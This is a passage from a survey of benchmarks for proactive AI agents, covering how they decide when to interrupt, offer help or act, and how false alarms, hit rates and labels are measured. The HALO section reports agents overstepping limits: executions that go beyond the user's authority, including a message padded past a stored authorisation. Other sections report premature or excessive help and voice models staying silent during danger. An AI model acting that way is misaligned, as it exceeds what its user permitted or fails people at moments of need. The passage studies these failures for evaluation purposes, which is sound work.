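| The agent was right to stay silent | 26 | 30 |
| The agent stayed silent when help was needed | 24 | 1 |

GPT-4o is a poor stand-in for the user, since it approved 59 of the 60 decisions that people had called wrong. The reward model is far better, but all ten of its mistakes were on cases where the agent stayed silent. It misjudged one in six of those cases, so its judgments are less reliable for agents that rarely offer help than for agents that often do. The check also seems to leave out poor offers made when the user did need help. The reward model has to judge such offers on the benchmark, but these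 120 cases don't show how well it does so.

The best F1 in October 2024 was 66.47%, from a small open model that Lu and colleagues had trained on their synthetic events. Its published percentages fit 112 accepted offers, 113 rejected offers, four correct silences and no misses, which means it spoke at about 98% of events. If it had also spoken at the four events where it was correctly silent, its F1 would still have been 65.7%, so the score gives almost no evidence that the model could tell when to stay quiet. Newer models may behave quite differently, but an agent that rarely stays quiet would still score well on this metric.

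Whether an event counts as a need also depends on what the agent proposes. When GPT-4o-mini could make one offer per event, the reward model accepted 35% of the offers. When it could make three at once, the reward model accepted at least one 65% of the time. Some of the increase may come from the reward model having three chances to approve an offer by mistake. But many of the apparent false alarms probably came at moments when a different kind of help would have been welcome.

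### Needs inferred from requests

*ProAgentBench* bases its labels on what people did rather than on anyone's opinion. It treats the events in which people used an AI model, such as DeepSeek or ChatGPT, as the moments when they needed help. Volunteers, mostly students, ran software that took a screenshot every second and started a new event whenever they switched applications. A vision model then examined up to six screenshots from each event to decide whether the person was using an AI model. It found such use in 7,222 of 28,528 events (25.3%).

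Real logs do have an advantage over scripts in their timing. People call on AI models in bursts, with long gaps in between. The authors measure this with

burstiness = (σ − μ) ÷ (σ + μ)

where μ is the average gap between calls and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Perfectly regular calls give −1, calls at random moments give about 0, and tightly clustered calls approach 1. The volunteers' calls scored 0.787. When a language model went through the same moments and decided when it would call for help, its calls scored only 0.166. An agent that does well on evenly spread synthetic needs may therefore do badly on a real afternoon, when five needs arrive in ten minutes and none for the next two hours.

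Training on 741 real examples raised the accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 57.3% to 74.0%. Training on the same number of synthetic examples raised it to only 62.1%. This is fairly good evidence that the real logs contain something the synthetic ones lack. But the real examples came from the same collection as the test examples, so the model may have partly learned when these students tend to open a chatbot.

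The main weakness of a log of requests is that people don't ask for help with problems they haven't noticed. Suppose the owner in the invented working day noticed 12 of the 20 needs and asked an AI model about each, but missed the other eight, including the forgotten invoice. Suppose also that nine of the cautious agent's 16 hits were for needs the owner had noticed and seven were for needs the owner had missed. Those seven moments count as quiet in the log, so the agent now has nine hits and 56 false alarms. Its precision falls from 25% to 14%, and the seven hits it lost were the interventions its owner most needed. Another agent that offered help with only the 12 needs the owner had already noticed would have a perfect hit rate.

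The log also dates each need by when the person asked. If the agent offers the right help two minutes before the person opens the chatbot, the offer counts as a false alarm, even though it is better timed, because it falls during an event labeled as quiet. The labels can also mark a moment as right for an offer when the person would rather ask. More than half of the recorded requests were for looking up information or answering factual questions, and someone who opens a chatbot for that may be happy to ask and might find it irritating if software kept asking the question for them.

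The test has a different mix of moments from the log. Its quiet moments were deliberately chosen to resemble moments of need, so that models couldn't score well just by recognising an idle screen. The published results imply that about half of the test moments are needs. An agent that speaks every time would therefore get an F1 of 66.7%, the same score LLaMA-3.1-8B got before training. GPT-4o-mini scored 68.1%, and the figures imply that it spoke at about 86% of the quiet moments. GPT-4o-mini would presumably do better over a whole day, with many easy quiet moments, but this test can't measure by how much.

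ESTP-Bench also takes its moments from a request, but the request comes before the moment to respond. A person wearing a camera asks a question that the video doesn't yet answer, and the assistant has to reply once the evidence appears. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,264 questions, with an average of 3.96 intervals per question in which a reply would be valid. Annotators set the limits of each interval by checking when an object is fully in view or when an event starts and ends.

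These labels record precisely when a question becomes answerable, which may not be when the person needs the answer. If someone asks where their keys are, the camera may capture the keys ten minutes before the person puts on a coat to leave. Since the question amounts to a preset rule, the benchmark tests how well an assistant times a reply and is of little use for judging whether it should start a conversation.

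Its score combines several kinds of error:

ESTP-F1 = 2 × ΣS ÷ (2 × ΣS + false alarms + misses)

Here S is the score for each timely reply, based on its quality and promptness, and ΣS is the total. Suppose a question has four valid intervals. An assistant that replies in three of them with S = 0.7 each, misses the fourth, and speaks twice at other times gets 4.2 ÷ 7.2, or 0.58. An assistant that gives three perfect replies, misses the fourth interval, and speaks three times at other times gets 0.60. A reader who sees only these scores can't tell whether mediocre replies or needless interruptions lowered them. Even results on the same videos may not be comparable, because *BLIP-Live* (2026) scores part of ESTP-Bench with a different metric, PAUC-F. Newer first-person benchmarks include EgoServe and EgoPro-Bench, which *ProactEgoMem* compares with its own.

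### Needs that people mark

For PIRA-Bench, three annotators each watched a recording of about 32 screenshots and wrote down what they thought the user would want to do next. If the user was chatting about a weekend meal, an annotator might write that an assistant should book a table. Chai and colleagues kept an intention if at least two of the three had written it.

No real user could confirm these intentions, because Chai and colleagues paired each recording with three invented profiles. For the same housing search, the agent should suggest buying an expensive home if the user is wealthy and renting a cheap one if the user is a student. The annotators guessed what each person would want. Other people who took the test got an F1 of 93.9%, which shows that people make similar guesses, but a real student might be looking at houses for their parents. The majority rule also removes anything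 that only one annotator spotted, so an agent's suggestion counts as wrong if it is based on the same observation.

The benchmark tests whether the agent can hold back suggestions during irrelevant activity, but not when it makes them within a recording. The agent's list of suggestions gets the same score whether it suggested the restaurant at the fifth screenshot or the last. Chai and colleagues mixed aimless browsing into every recording, then removed it from the recordings that contained real intentions to see what changed. GPT-5.2's precision was 92% without the browsing and 51% with it, while the share of intentions it caught barely changed. A dataset without irrelevant activity would therefore have greatly overstated the model's precision.

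Some recordings contain only aimless browsing, and there the right answer is to suggest nothing. Chai and colleagues count the average number of suggestions per empty recording, n, and convert it to a score of

1 ÷ (1 + ln(1 + n))

which they multiply by the F1 from the other recordings. Reversing the formula recovers the counts. GPT-5.2 without any supporting software made about eight suggestions per empty recording. Seed-1.8, which had the best overall score when it ran inside the authors' own framework, made about 1.7, and people made about one in every 25 recordings. The logarithm hides much of this. Going from no suggestions to one costs 41 points, but going from eight to 16 costs only about five, though a user would surely notice the difference.

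LatentNeeds-Bench comes closest to recording what a person wanted. Xie and colleagues worked with 143 users and collected about 2,100 sessions, some from the internet. They asked the people concerned, or others who knew the field, to correct draft labels by deleting, adding and rewriting needs. They set aside 100 sessions for the benchmark, which cover meetings, lessons and daily life and contain 3,936 turns of speech.

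Even so, a need counts the same whether the speaker or an outsider confirmed it. People correcting a transcript afterwards may also count more turns as needs than they would have at the time. They labelled 41.9% of the turns as needs. Xie and colleagues equate 60 turns with about 30 minutes, so the labels imply roughly 50 needs an hour. Someone in a meeting is unlikely to welcome a message every 70 seconds. The labels probably mark turns at which some useful remark was possible, which is a much weaker standard than whether the person would have wanted an interruption.

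Xie and colleagues' own model, IntentFlow, had the highest balanced accuracy, at 84.2%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 80.8%. But they trained IntentFlow on other sessions from the same collection, so it may have learned these labellers' habits. They also ran each model with three prompts, one that encouraged it to speak, one that discouraged it and one that did neither, and reported the best result. A developer who has to choose a prompt before seeing the answers would probably get slightly lower accuracy.

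### A wrong offer at the right moment

The datasets also differ in how they score an agent that speaks at a moment of need but offers the wrong thing. Suppose the owner needs the contract and the agent offers to tidy the inbox. *ProAgentBench*, *ProEvent* and ProVoice-Bench would count the need as detected and assess the offer separately. In ProactiveBench the user rejects the offer, so it counts as a false alarm. In LatentNeeds-Bench a judge model marks the reply as wrong, and the agent gets no credit for that need, just as if it had said nothing.

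The choice can change the hit rate a lot. Suppose six of the cautious agent's 16 interventions at moments of need offer the wrong kind of help. If any intervention at the right moment counts, its hit rate is 16 ÷ 20, or 80%. Under LatentNeeds-Bench's rule, it is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. ProactiveBench divides accepted offers by accepted offers plus silent misses, which leaves out the six bad offers and gives 10 ÷ 14, or 71%. By that formula, an agent that speaks at every opportunity has a hit rate of 100% if the user accepts at least one offer.

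### What a false alarm is a share of

Papers use "false alarm" and similar terms for rates with different denominators. The cautious agent intervened 65 times, 49 of them when there was no need, and there were 980 quiet moments. Its false alarm rate is therefore 75% as a share of interventions, but 5% as a share of quiet moments.

| Definition | Used by | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Needless interventions ÷ all interventions | ProactiveBench | 49 ÷ 65 = 75% |
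| Quiet moments with an intervention ÷ all quiet moments | *ProEvent*, ProVoice-Bench | 49 ÷ 980 = 5% |
| Needless suggestions ÷ recordings without a need | PIRA-Bench | About 5, if each recording lasts an hour |

The same behaviour can score 75% or 5% depending on the measure, so a reader can't rank figures from different papers. The best model on ProactiveBench had a "false alarm" figure of 50%, and GPT-5.1's false detection rate on *ProEvent* was 24%. On the invented day, an agent with 16 hits and a 50% share of false alarms would disturb its owner needlessly 16 times. An agent that intervened at 24% of the quiet moments would do so 235 times, even though its figure looks about twice as good.

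The ProactiveBench model still had 113 rejected offers and only four correct silences, so it spoke on 97% of the occasions when it would have done better to say nothing or to offer something else. Lu and colleagues' figure of 50% is correct by their definition, but it is much lower because its denominator also includes the model's accepted offers.

A reader can convert one kind of figure into the other if a paper also gives the hit rate, H, and the prevalence of needs, π. With F as the share of quiet moments at which the agent intervened,

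needless share of interventions = F(1 − π) ÷ (F(1 − π) + Hπ)

For Qwen3-Omni on ProVoice-Bench, F is 16.9%, H is 74.2% and π is about one half, so about 19% of its interventions were needless. At the same F and H, on a day when only 2% of moments called for an intervention, 92% of its interventions would be needless. The conversion assumes that every intervention at a moment of need counts as a hit, so it doesn't work for ProactiveBench. The simplest remedy is for authors to publish the counts of all four outcomes, and to count poor offers at moments of need separately, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they want.

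### What to record at each decision opportunity

Better labels require a fuller record of each decision opportunity. Tang and colleagues provide a good starting point in their formal model, where the history available to an agent consists of its observations, the current instructions, the verified permissions, its own earlier actions and people's responses to them. The response to an action comes after it, so it isn't part of what the agent knew when it chose. A dataset should keep that separation and add information about the label. For the contract reminder, a record might look like this:

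| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The time span, and how the tester selected it | 10:40:00 to 10:40:36, one of 1,000 slices, all of them kept |
| What the agent could observe | The client's email, a meeting that ended at 10:30, a contract that nobody had opened |
| Requests, preset rules and permissions in force | No request or rule about the contract; the agent may read mail and notify the owner, but not send anything |
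| The agent's choice and its estimate of need | It sent a reminder; it put the chance of a need at 70% |
| Who labelled the moment, when, and what they had seen | The owner, that evening, knowing how the day had ended |
| The label, the acceptable window and the kind of help wanted | A need; 10:30 to 11:30; a suggestion |
| What happened afterwards | The owner opened the contract at 10:52 and sent it at 11:20 |

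Testers often discard most of the quiet moments to save labelling, so it matters how they choose which to keep. If a tester keeps all 20 moments of need and a random 20 of the 980 quiet ones, each false alarm in the sample stands for 49 in the full day. Anyone who knows the sampling rate can correct for this. If the tester instead picked quiet moments that looked difficult, as in *ProAgentBench*, nobody can work out the full day's false-alarm rate from them.

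Silent moments should have the same entries as interventions, including the agent's estimate of need, so that a tester can draw an ROC curve.

A single yes-or-no label also leaves out too much. It would be better to ask the owner whether there was something to do, whether they had already noticed it, and whether they would have wanted to hear about it just then. An owner who hadn't noticed the client's email would answer yes, no and yes, but someone labelling from a log of the owner's requests would have marked that moment as quiet. In a meeting, the same owner might say that there was something to do but that they didn't want to hear about it then, even where someone labelling from a transcript would have marked a need.

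## Whether people agree on the moment, and which way models miss it

Most labels record one person's answer, or a majority's. If two people in the same conversation would have wanted a message at different times, a model's score on a test with a single right moment depends partly on whose opinion was recorded. Two studies from October 2026 collected enough human judgments to examine this disagreement. In both, models mostly erred by intervening too early or doing too much, though other recent experiments suggest the opposite.

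Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, asked people when they would have wanted help in a conversation they had just had. Their benchmark, PITCH, comes from 35 typed group chats. They recruited 89 people, many from universities, and put them in groups of two to four. In 21 chats the group discussed a research question, and in the other 14 it planned a trip or an event. Each session had four steps:

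1. The group chats for 15 to 25 minutes.
2. Each person rereads the transcript and writes factual messages that could have helped, such as prices or evidence for a claim. They can use a search tool and an AI drafting tool.
3. Everyone judges each message separately. They mark the ideal turn for it and a window, which runs from the turn where the message becomes relevant to the last turn where it is still useful. They can also say that it should not appear at all.
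4. They see one another's judgments and may change their own.

This produced 384 messages and 1,091 judgments. Wang and colleagues then had a language model remove phrases such as "as you mentioned earlier", which would reveal where a message belonged. A model under test receives the finished message and only has to choose when to send it. It doesn't have to notice a need or find any facts.

### Agreement on windows but not on turns

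Everyone in the group agreed on the ideal turn for only 30% of the messages, but 77% had at least one turn that everyone found acceptable. The typical gap between the earliest and latest turns chosen as ideal was two turns, though for a tenth of the messages it was 19 or more.

In their first, independent judgments, a person's ideal turn matched that of 31.3% of the rest of the group on average, and fell inside the windows of 67.7%. After the last step, these figures rose to 40.6% and 76.1%. Some of the increase may be due to deference, although people kept their original ideal turn in 85% of the judgments they reconsidered.

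People tended to agree on the timing when the chat contained an obvious cue, such as someone asking what the bus costs. They disagreed more when a message would have been useful at two points. For example, one suggestion about snacks fitted both when food first came up and when it came up again much later. Wang and colleagues treat these as different valid uses of the same message, so they don't reduce the judgments to one correct turn.

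Averaging would go badly wrong in such cases. Suppose three people judge a message as follows:

| | Ideal turn | Acceptable window |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 12 | 10–16 |
| Second person | 17 | 14–20 |
| Third person | 34 | 30–36 |

The average ideal turn is 21, which is outside all three windows, while turn 15 is inside two of them. A test should therefore keep each person's window and score an intervention by the share of people whose window contains it.

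A personal agent usually has one owner, and then only the owner's window matters. But testers often hire labellers to stand in for the owner. In PITCH, one participant in a conversation chose a turn outside another participant's window about a quarter of the time. Labellers who only read a log of the conversation would probably do worse.

### With the whole transcript and without it

Wang and colleagues tested 15 models in 28 configurations under three conditions. In the easiest, the model gets the whole transcript and picks a turn. In the hardest, it gets the chat one turn at a time and outputs yes or no after each, and its first yes is final. The third condition also runs turn by turn, but the model gets the next five turns before it answers. The table shows how often a placement matched at least one participant's ideal turn, fell in at least one window, or fell in every window. The last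 column covers only the 296 messages that had a window shared by everyone.

| | Someone's ideal turn | Someone's window | Everyone's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Models, live with five turns of lookahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Lay people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| A random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

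When models had the whole transcript (first row), they missed every ideal turn for 42% of the messages but fell outside every window for only 7%. Scoring by ideal turns instead of windows would therefore make a nearly solved task look much harder than it is.

The drop between the first and third rows is much larger. The models placed messages well when they could see the finished conversation, but when they had to decide live, they placed about half of their messages outside every window. A benchmark that gives a model the complete conversation can therefore greatly overstate how well it would do in use.

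Nearly all the live errors came from speaking too early. Models sent 46.4% of their messages before anyone's window had opened and only 1.0% after every window had closed. They typically spoke about 27% of the way through a conversation, while participants placed the messages about 49% of the way through. On average, models spoke 11 turns too early, which probably explains why five turns of lookahead helped so little.

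### How much of the earliness comes from the test

The people who labeled PITCH knew how the conversation went. Suppose a group mentions hotels in passing at turn 8 and chooses one at turn 40. With hindsight, turn 40 is the best place for a message about hotel prices. But nobody can know at turn 8 that the topic will return, so sending the message then is reasonable, even though the labels count it as an error.

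Wang and colleagues also gave the live task to lay people who hadn't been in the chats. They were often early too, and placed 39.7% of the messages before any window had opened. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from having to decide live rather than from something specific to language models.

The evidence that people do better than models is weak. Wang and colleagues report 192 lay placements in one place and 331 in another, and with either number, the 4.7-point lead on ideal turns could be due to chance. They also excluded people who seemed to pick the first available turns without reading. This is sensible quality control, but it removes early placements from the human results, and they applied no such filter to the models. The lead is also only over the average model. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched someone's ideal turn for 32.8% of the messages, compared with 23.7%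 for lay people.

The rule that the first yes is final also makes early errors more likely. Suppose the first window opens after turn 20, and a model wrongly says yes at just 3% of the turns before that. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it speaks too early is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

That is almost exactly the measured rate. A low false-alarm rate per turn can therefore produce a high rate of early messages, because the model has many chances to speak too soon and can't take a message back. It is late only if it stays silent at every turn of the window.

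The models in PITCH rarely held a message too long. Of the messages they were still holding when a window opened, they sent roughly 94% inside one. This suggests that their threshold for sending a message was too low for the task. Raising it would reduce the early messages, but PITCH's results don't show how many windows the models would then miss.

The prompt may have lowered the criterion further by telling each model that it had information that could help the group and would contribute it as a message. This was usually true, since only 44 of the 1,091 judgments (4%) were that a message should not appear. But a real agent would not normally start a conversation with a finished message about something nobody has mentioned yet.

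Wang and colleagues also examined the reasons that 13 of the models gave for saying yes. Another model classified 4,349 of these explanations. In 92.8%, the only reason given was that the message was relevant. In 7.0%, the reason was that this was the right moment, and in 0.14%, or about six, the model considered waiting. The last figure leaves out every turn at which a model considered waiting and then waited, so it doesn't show how often the models considered waiting overall. The 92.8% is more informative. Even when the choice of moment was final, the models almost always argued that the message fitted the conversation, which is true at many turns, rather than that it fitted this turn better than a later one.

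### HALO's levels of action

Because PITCH supplies the message, it can't test whether an agent chooses the right kind of help, and it barely tests whether the agent should help at all. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests both. It uses 50 simulated lives, each with email, a calendar, chat, contacts, a wallet, a database and some text files. Each life has eight scenarios, and in each one a need develops over four to six events. The need may be a missing prerequisite, a blocked activity, a risk or an optional opportunity.

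The test can stop after any event. The agent sees the events so far, looks up whatever it wants in the apps and files, and then issues one command or none. Pei and colleagues collected 800 responses from each of ten models, for 8,000 in all. Twenty annotators sorted the responses into four levels:

- L0 (observation): the agent reads or watches but does not intervene.
- L1 (attention): it points something out, for example by notifying the user or flagging an email.
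- L2 (preparation): it prepares something for later, such as a draft payment, without committing the user to anything.
- L3 (execution): it does something with outside effects or changes the user's commitments, such as sending a message, paying or deleting an event.

In the terms used so far, L0 is silence, L1 and L2 are forms of assistance, and L3 is acting. There is no level for asking, because HALO's notifications never get a reply. An agent that is unsure whether it may do something can't check with the user first.

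One annotator then accepted or rejected each response. When annotators rejected a silence, they recorded it as "inaction". When they rejected an intervention, they said whether it was premature or belated, and whether it was insufficient or excessive.

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest acceptability, at 72.88%, and GPT-OSS-20B the lowest, at 30.38%. Annotators rejected 3,575 responses and marked 2,188 of them (61.20% of rejections and 27% of all responses) as premature, excessive or both. Premature interventions were about three times as common as belated ones, and excessive help about twice as common as insufficient help.

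Doing too little was still a substantial problem. Inactive, belated or insufficient responses made up at most 39% of the rejections, a figure that counts responses twice if they were both belated and insufficient. For four of the ten models, premature and excessive responses made up no more than half of the rejections.

### Never wrongly silent, and 55% acceptable

Qwen3.8-27B had no wrongful inaction at all, yet annotators accepted only 55.13% of its responses. The published percentages and counts allow a comparison with the best model:

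| Of 800 responses | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted interventions | 401 | 438 |
| Rejected interventions | 158 | 359 |
| Accepted silences | 182 | 3 |
| Rejected silences | 59 | 0 |
| Acceptability | 72.88% | 55.13% |

Qwen was silent only three times, so it could hardly have been wrongly silent often. It made 37 more acceptable interventions than Gemini, but also 201 more unacceptable ones. A test that counted only acceptable interventions would rank Qwen first. Gemini leads because HALO also gives credit for staying silent when an agent should.

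Gemini ran an average of 16.7 commands before an accepted silence, most of them to look things up, compared with 14.7 before an accepted intervention. When it stayed silent, it seems to have investigated first and then decided that there was nothing to do yet.

A model that intervenes more often can have higher or lower acceptability. Pei and colleagues compared pairs of models at checkpoints that both had faced. Qwen3.8-27B intervened 27 percentage points more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, and its acceptability was 14 points higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its acceptability was 15 points lower. It gained 6 points from additional good interventions and lost 21 by intervening when it should have stayed silent. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of intervening more, but they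 do show that making an agent quieter doesn't always improve it.

### Evidence and permission

Models that looked things up more often also did better. Across the ten models, the correlation between the average number of retrieval rounds and acceptability was 0.885. Among L1 responses, annotators accepted 59.0% when the agent had read something in the database or files, and 40.8% when it had not. They marked 5.2% of the first group as insufficient, compared with 15.5% of the second.

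About half of that 18-point gap seems to reflect differences between the models and the checkpoints. When Pei and colleagues controlled for both, reading the records was associated with a 9-point increase in acceptability. HALO's design also guarantees some benefit from reading them, because its scenario-writing instructions required the best intervention to depend on a fact hidden in the database or a file. In a real mailbox, the email alone will sometimes contain enough information to choose the best intervention.

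An agent can retrieve a rule and still break it. In one scenario, a stored authorisation allowed the agent to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator marked its message as excessive. Both agents chose L3 at the same moment, so they would have received the same score for timing and for level of action.

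Scope problems were common even when the timing was right. Among rejected interventions with acceptable timing, 76% of the L3 responses were excessive. These executions tended to go beyond what the situation or the user's authority supported. Of the L1 responses in the same group, 53% were insufficient, and these reminders tended to leave out details that would have made them useful.

### One verdict per response

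HALO has only one verdict for each response, so it can't measure how often a second annotator would agree. The same annotator judged every model on a given scenario, which makes comparisons between models fairer. But a strict or lenient annotator can still change the absolute scores, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had broadly similar backgrounds.

In PITCH, a person's chosen turn was acceptable to another member of the same group 76% of the time. If agreement in HALO is similar, even a perfectly sensible agent might not score much above the best model's 73%. The tasks are too different to apply the 76% figure directly to HALO, but without repeated verdicts nobody can tell how much models can still improve.

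Two details of HALO suggest real disagreement. Before the main study, pairs of reviewers checked whether each scenario was sound, including its timing, and disagreed on whether to approve 165 of the 400 (41%). Pei and colleagues also trained a small model on 7,600 responses to predict the annotators' verdicts. It was right for 56% of 400 other responses, while always guessing "accept" would have been right about 55% of the time overall. This could mean that the model is a poor judge or that the annotators' verdicts were inconsistent.

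A language model wrote the scenarios, and its instructions required each one to include at least one point where intervening would be too early and another where it would be too late. The 61.20% therefore depends partly on how many early checkpoints the scenarios contain. It doesn't estimate how often agents overreach in ordinary life, where most moments contain no developing need.

### Models and people on the same puzzles

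A tutoring study provides separate evidence that models intervene too soon. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a small language model play a student who reasoned through a problem in writing. A teacher saw the reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once. In a second condition, the teacher first read all the reasoning and learned whether the answer was correct.

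Four AI models acted as teachers for a student working on 1,500 problems in mathematics, debugging and brain teasers. When the models watched live, they interrupted 90% of the time, on average 18% of the way through. With full information, they interrupted 54% of the time, on average 56% of the way through. GPT-5.2, watching live, interrupted on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. With full information, the models interrupted on less than 3% of such problems.

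Fifty people did the same job on 30 of the brain teasers, half of them live and half with full information.

| Live, on the same 30 puzzles | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted | 94% | 74% |
| Average point of interruption | 24% of the way through | 74% of the way through |
| Interrupted when the student would have succeeded | 72% | 37% |

The student would have failed on 24 of the 30 puzzles, so frequent intervention was partly justified. The rates in the table imply that models intervened in about 99% of those failures and people in about 83%. The models missed fewer failures but raised false alarms about twice as often, as an agent with a lower criterion for intervening would. It is harder to justify how early they intervened, since GPT-5.2 usually interrupted before it had seen 100 characters, when the student had hardly had time to make a mistake.

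This study shares some of PITCH's limitations. The students are simulated, and a teacher that waits gains nothing from a second chance to speak. But the human teachers worked under the same rules and waited much longer, so the rules alone can't explain why the models spoke so early.

### Models that speak too rarely

Voice models often have the opposite problem and stay silent when they should speak. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. Four commercial models, including GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, interrupted in only 0% to 8.8% of the cases that called for it, such as when there was a danger at home or on the road. When they were supposed to wait for the user to finish, they stayed silent 89% to 99.8% of the time. Moshi, an open model, interrupted in 67.5% of the cases that called for it, but none of those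 interruptions gave the help the situation required.

In *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason. They recorded 40 monologues in several versions that differ only in one sentence, which is neutral, states a falsehood, announces something dangerous or asks the model a question. They also shortened the pauses so that a model couldn't just wait for a gap.

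Across seven model configurations, a falsehood or a danger changed the chance that the model would start speaking by at most six percentage points compared with a neutral sentence. Telling the model beforehand to interrupt if the speaker said something wrong made little difference. Pauses mattered far more, as the results for PersonaPlex show:

| Share of trials in which PersonaPlex began to speak | Neutral sentence | False claim |
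|---|---|---|
| No pause | 10% | 7% |
| Pause of 1.5 seconds | 83% | 79% |

The model seems to favour silence when there is no pause and speech when there is one. In both cases it can't distinguish moments of need from other moments, so its sensitivity is about zero. A test with only one of these conditions would show a clear tendency towards silence or speech, but not this more basic fault.

The models rarely raised the problem even when they had a chance to speak. When Peng and colleagues left ten seconds of silence after the sentence, Moshi and PersonaPlex challenged the false claim in only 14% and 15% of their replies. They warned about the danger in 4% and 7%. Most of the other replies continued the topic without mentioning the problem.

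Models are also passive outside speech. *DigitalCoach* (2026) covers 36 sessions in which models coached people through using software. The models didn't point out mistakes unless the learner asked. Questions made up 29% of what learners said to them, compared with 13% in sessions with human coaches. On first-person video, *ProactEgoMem* found that 67% to 93% of the interventions it could match to an event began late, typically by 1 to 3.5 seconds. The models seemed to react to events instead of anticipating them.

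ProactBench also fits this pattern, as most models failed to add anything useful once a task was done. In 44% of the 1,079 failures that Harfi and colleagues classified, the model closed with generic pleasantries, and in 45% it repeated what it had already delivered. But a model could do better when it saw the grading criteria, so Harfi and colleagues attribute the failures to default behaviour rather than a lack of ability.

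### How the set-up changes the direction of error

These results conflict less than they appear to, because a model's readiness to act seems to depend heavily on whether acting or not acting is the normal choice in the situation. In PITCH, HALO and the tutoring study, the tester gives the model the role of helper and repeatedly asks it whether to help now. The voice models are not asked, and have to talk over someone to intervene. In ProactBench, the user has just signalled that the work is finished.

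Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *ProACT* how large this effect can be. They collected 3,244 moments from group work, such as meetings and software discussions, and labelled half as calling for silence. When GPT-5.4 had to produce the next message, it replied at all the moments labelled for silence. When it was instructed to check whether the group was stuck and allowed to say nothing, it replied at 39.3% of them. Using only the first set-up would have measured the lack of a silent option rather than the model's judgment.

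But better instructions don't always help. Teo and colleagues told their teachers to intervene only if truly necessary, and the results were much the same. Yang and colleagues' instructions may have worked better because they gave GPT-5.4 a procedure for recognising when a group needs help, while a request for restraint doesn't change what the model treats as necessary.

The same experiment suggests that many moments have no single right answer. Another model, GPT-5.4 Nano, rated only 34.8% of GPT-5.4's replies at moments labelled for silence as inappropriate. It also rated 83.5% of the silences at moments labelled for intervention as appropriate, often because the group was already sorting out the problem. The judge may be too lenient, but PITCH's wide windows also imply that speaking now and speaking a few turns later can both be fine. Testers could label such moments as optional and leave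 them out of both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

Both kinds of error can also appear on one benchmark. Chen and colleagues describe an agent on KnowU-Bench that failed to open the browser at 8:10 for a grandmother who checks the weather then every morning. They also describe one that started shopping in an app when nothing called for it.

Developers can deliberately reverse the usual direction of error, so that an agent misses needs more often than it raises false alarms. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice agent that joins meetings after reading a shared document. It speaks when the group gets a fact wrong or can't find one, but only if the problem is still there a few turns later. In tests on synthetic discussions of 180 research papers, with planted errors, gaps and self-corrections, the agent intervened in 91% of the gaps and 77% of the errors, missing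 about 13% of the needs overall. It raised false alarms in only 3% of the cases where the group solved the problem itself.

Jarvis deliberately said nothing about many of the planted errors because they brought in facts from a different document, which it couldn't check. Despite the delay, 98% of its interventions came within two or three turns of the problem. Oh and colleagues also had 23 people compare two versions of the agent in live video meetings. More of them preferred the version that raised a virtual hand and waited to be invited to speak over the one that spoke up directly when there was an opening.

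## Whether simulated users and replays predict real use

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the agents acted on recordings or for simulated users. Someone with an agent in their own mailbox may respond differently, so a developer needs to know whether a good score in these tests predicts that people will be better off with the agent.

### Why testers replay and simulate

Studies with real users are slow and small. *Memento* (2026), for example, tested a wearable assistant that brings up a person's earlier memories unasked. Its data come from 25 sessions over two to four days, or about seven hours of use. Such studies are also intrusive, because the agent has to watch people's private activity and sometimes interrupts them at a bad moment. A replay avoids these problems and gives every model the same moments, so one model can't score higher because its users happened to be in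 easier situations.

Agents may also not be ready for real users. Andrist and colleagues tested models on recordings of physical tasks and found such large gaps in timing that they consider usability studies premature. They cite a review of proactive voice assistants in which only five studies used a working prototype. In most of the others, a person secretly played the assistant.

As with the hospital alerts, though, the people in a recording can't react to the system being tested. Andrist and colleagues used recordings of people whose assistant waited for them to say something like "I'm done, what's next?" The recordings can't show whether they would have finished sooner, or stopped checking their own work, if the assistant had spoken first.

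### A simulated phone user

A simulated user can respond to what the agent does. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PARE-Bench, which has 143 tasks on a simulated phone with nine everyday apps, including email, calendar, messaging and shopping. An agent might, for example, see a half-finished shopping list and a roommate's text about running out of soap, and offer to add soap to the list.

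The user and the agent work with the same apps in different ways. For the user, each app is a set of screens, and each screen allows only certain actions. To send a message, the user has to open the app, find the conversation, open it and then write. The agent can do the same thing with a single command. Each turn goes as follows:

1. The simulated user, played by GPT-5-mini, takes one action. It knows its own goal but sees only the current screen and shortened notifications.
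2. The agent sees that action and the full text of any new message. It can take up to five steps, in which it may read anything but change nothing. It then either waits or proposes a task.
3. The user accepts the proposal, rejects it, or ignores it and keeps looking around. Its instructions tell it to be strict and to reject vague proposals.
4. If the user accepts, the agent can change things in the apps and has up to 10 steps to do the work.

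A run lasts at most 10 turns, and software then checks whether the apps are in the right state. Because the agent can't change anything without approval, PARE-Bench tests when an agent makes an offer but not whether it would overstep its authority.

The table shows five of the seven models, all from 2025.

| | Tasks completed | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% |
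| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 12.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 28.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 20.5% | 63.7% |
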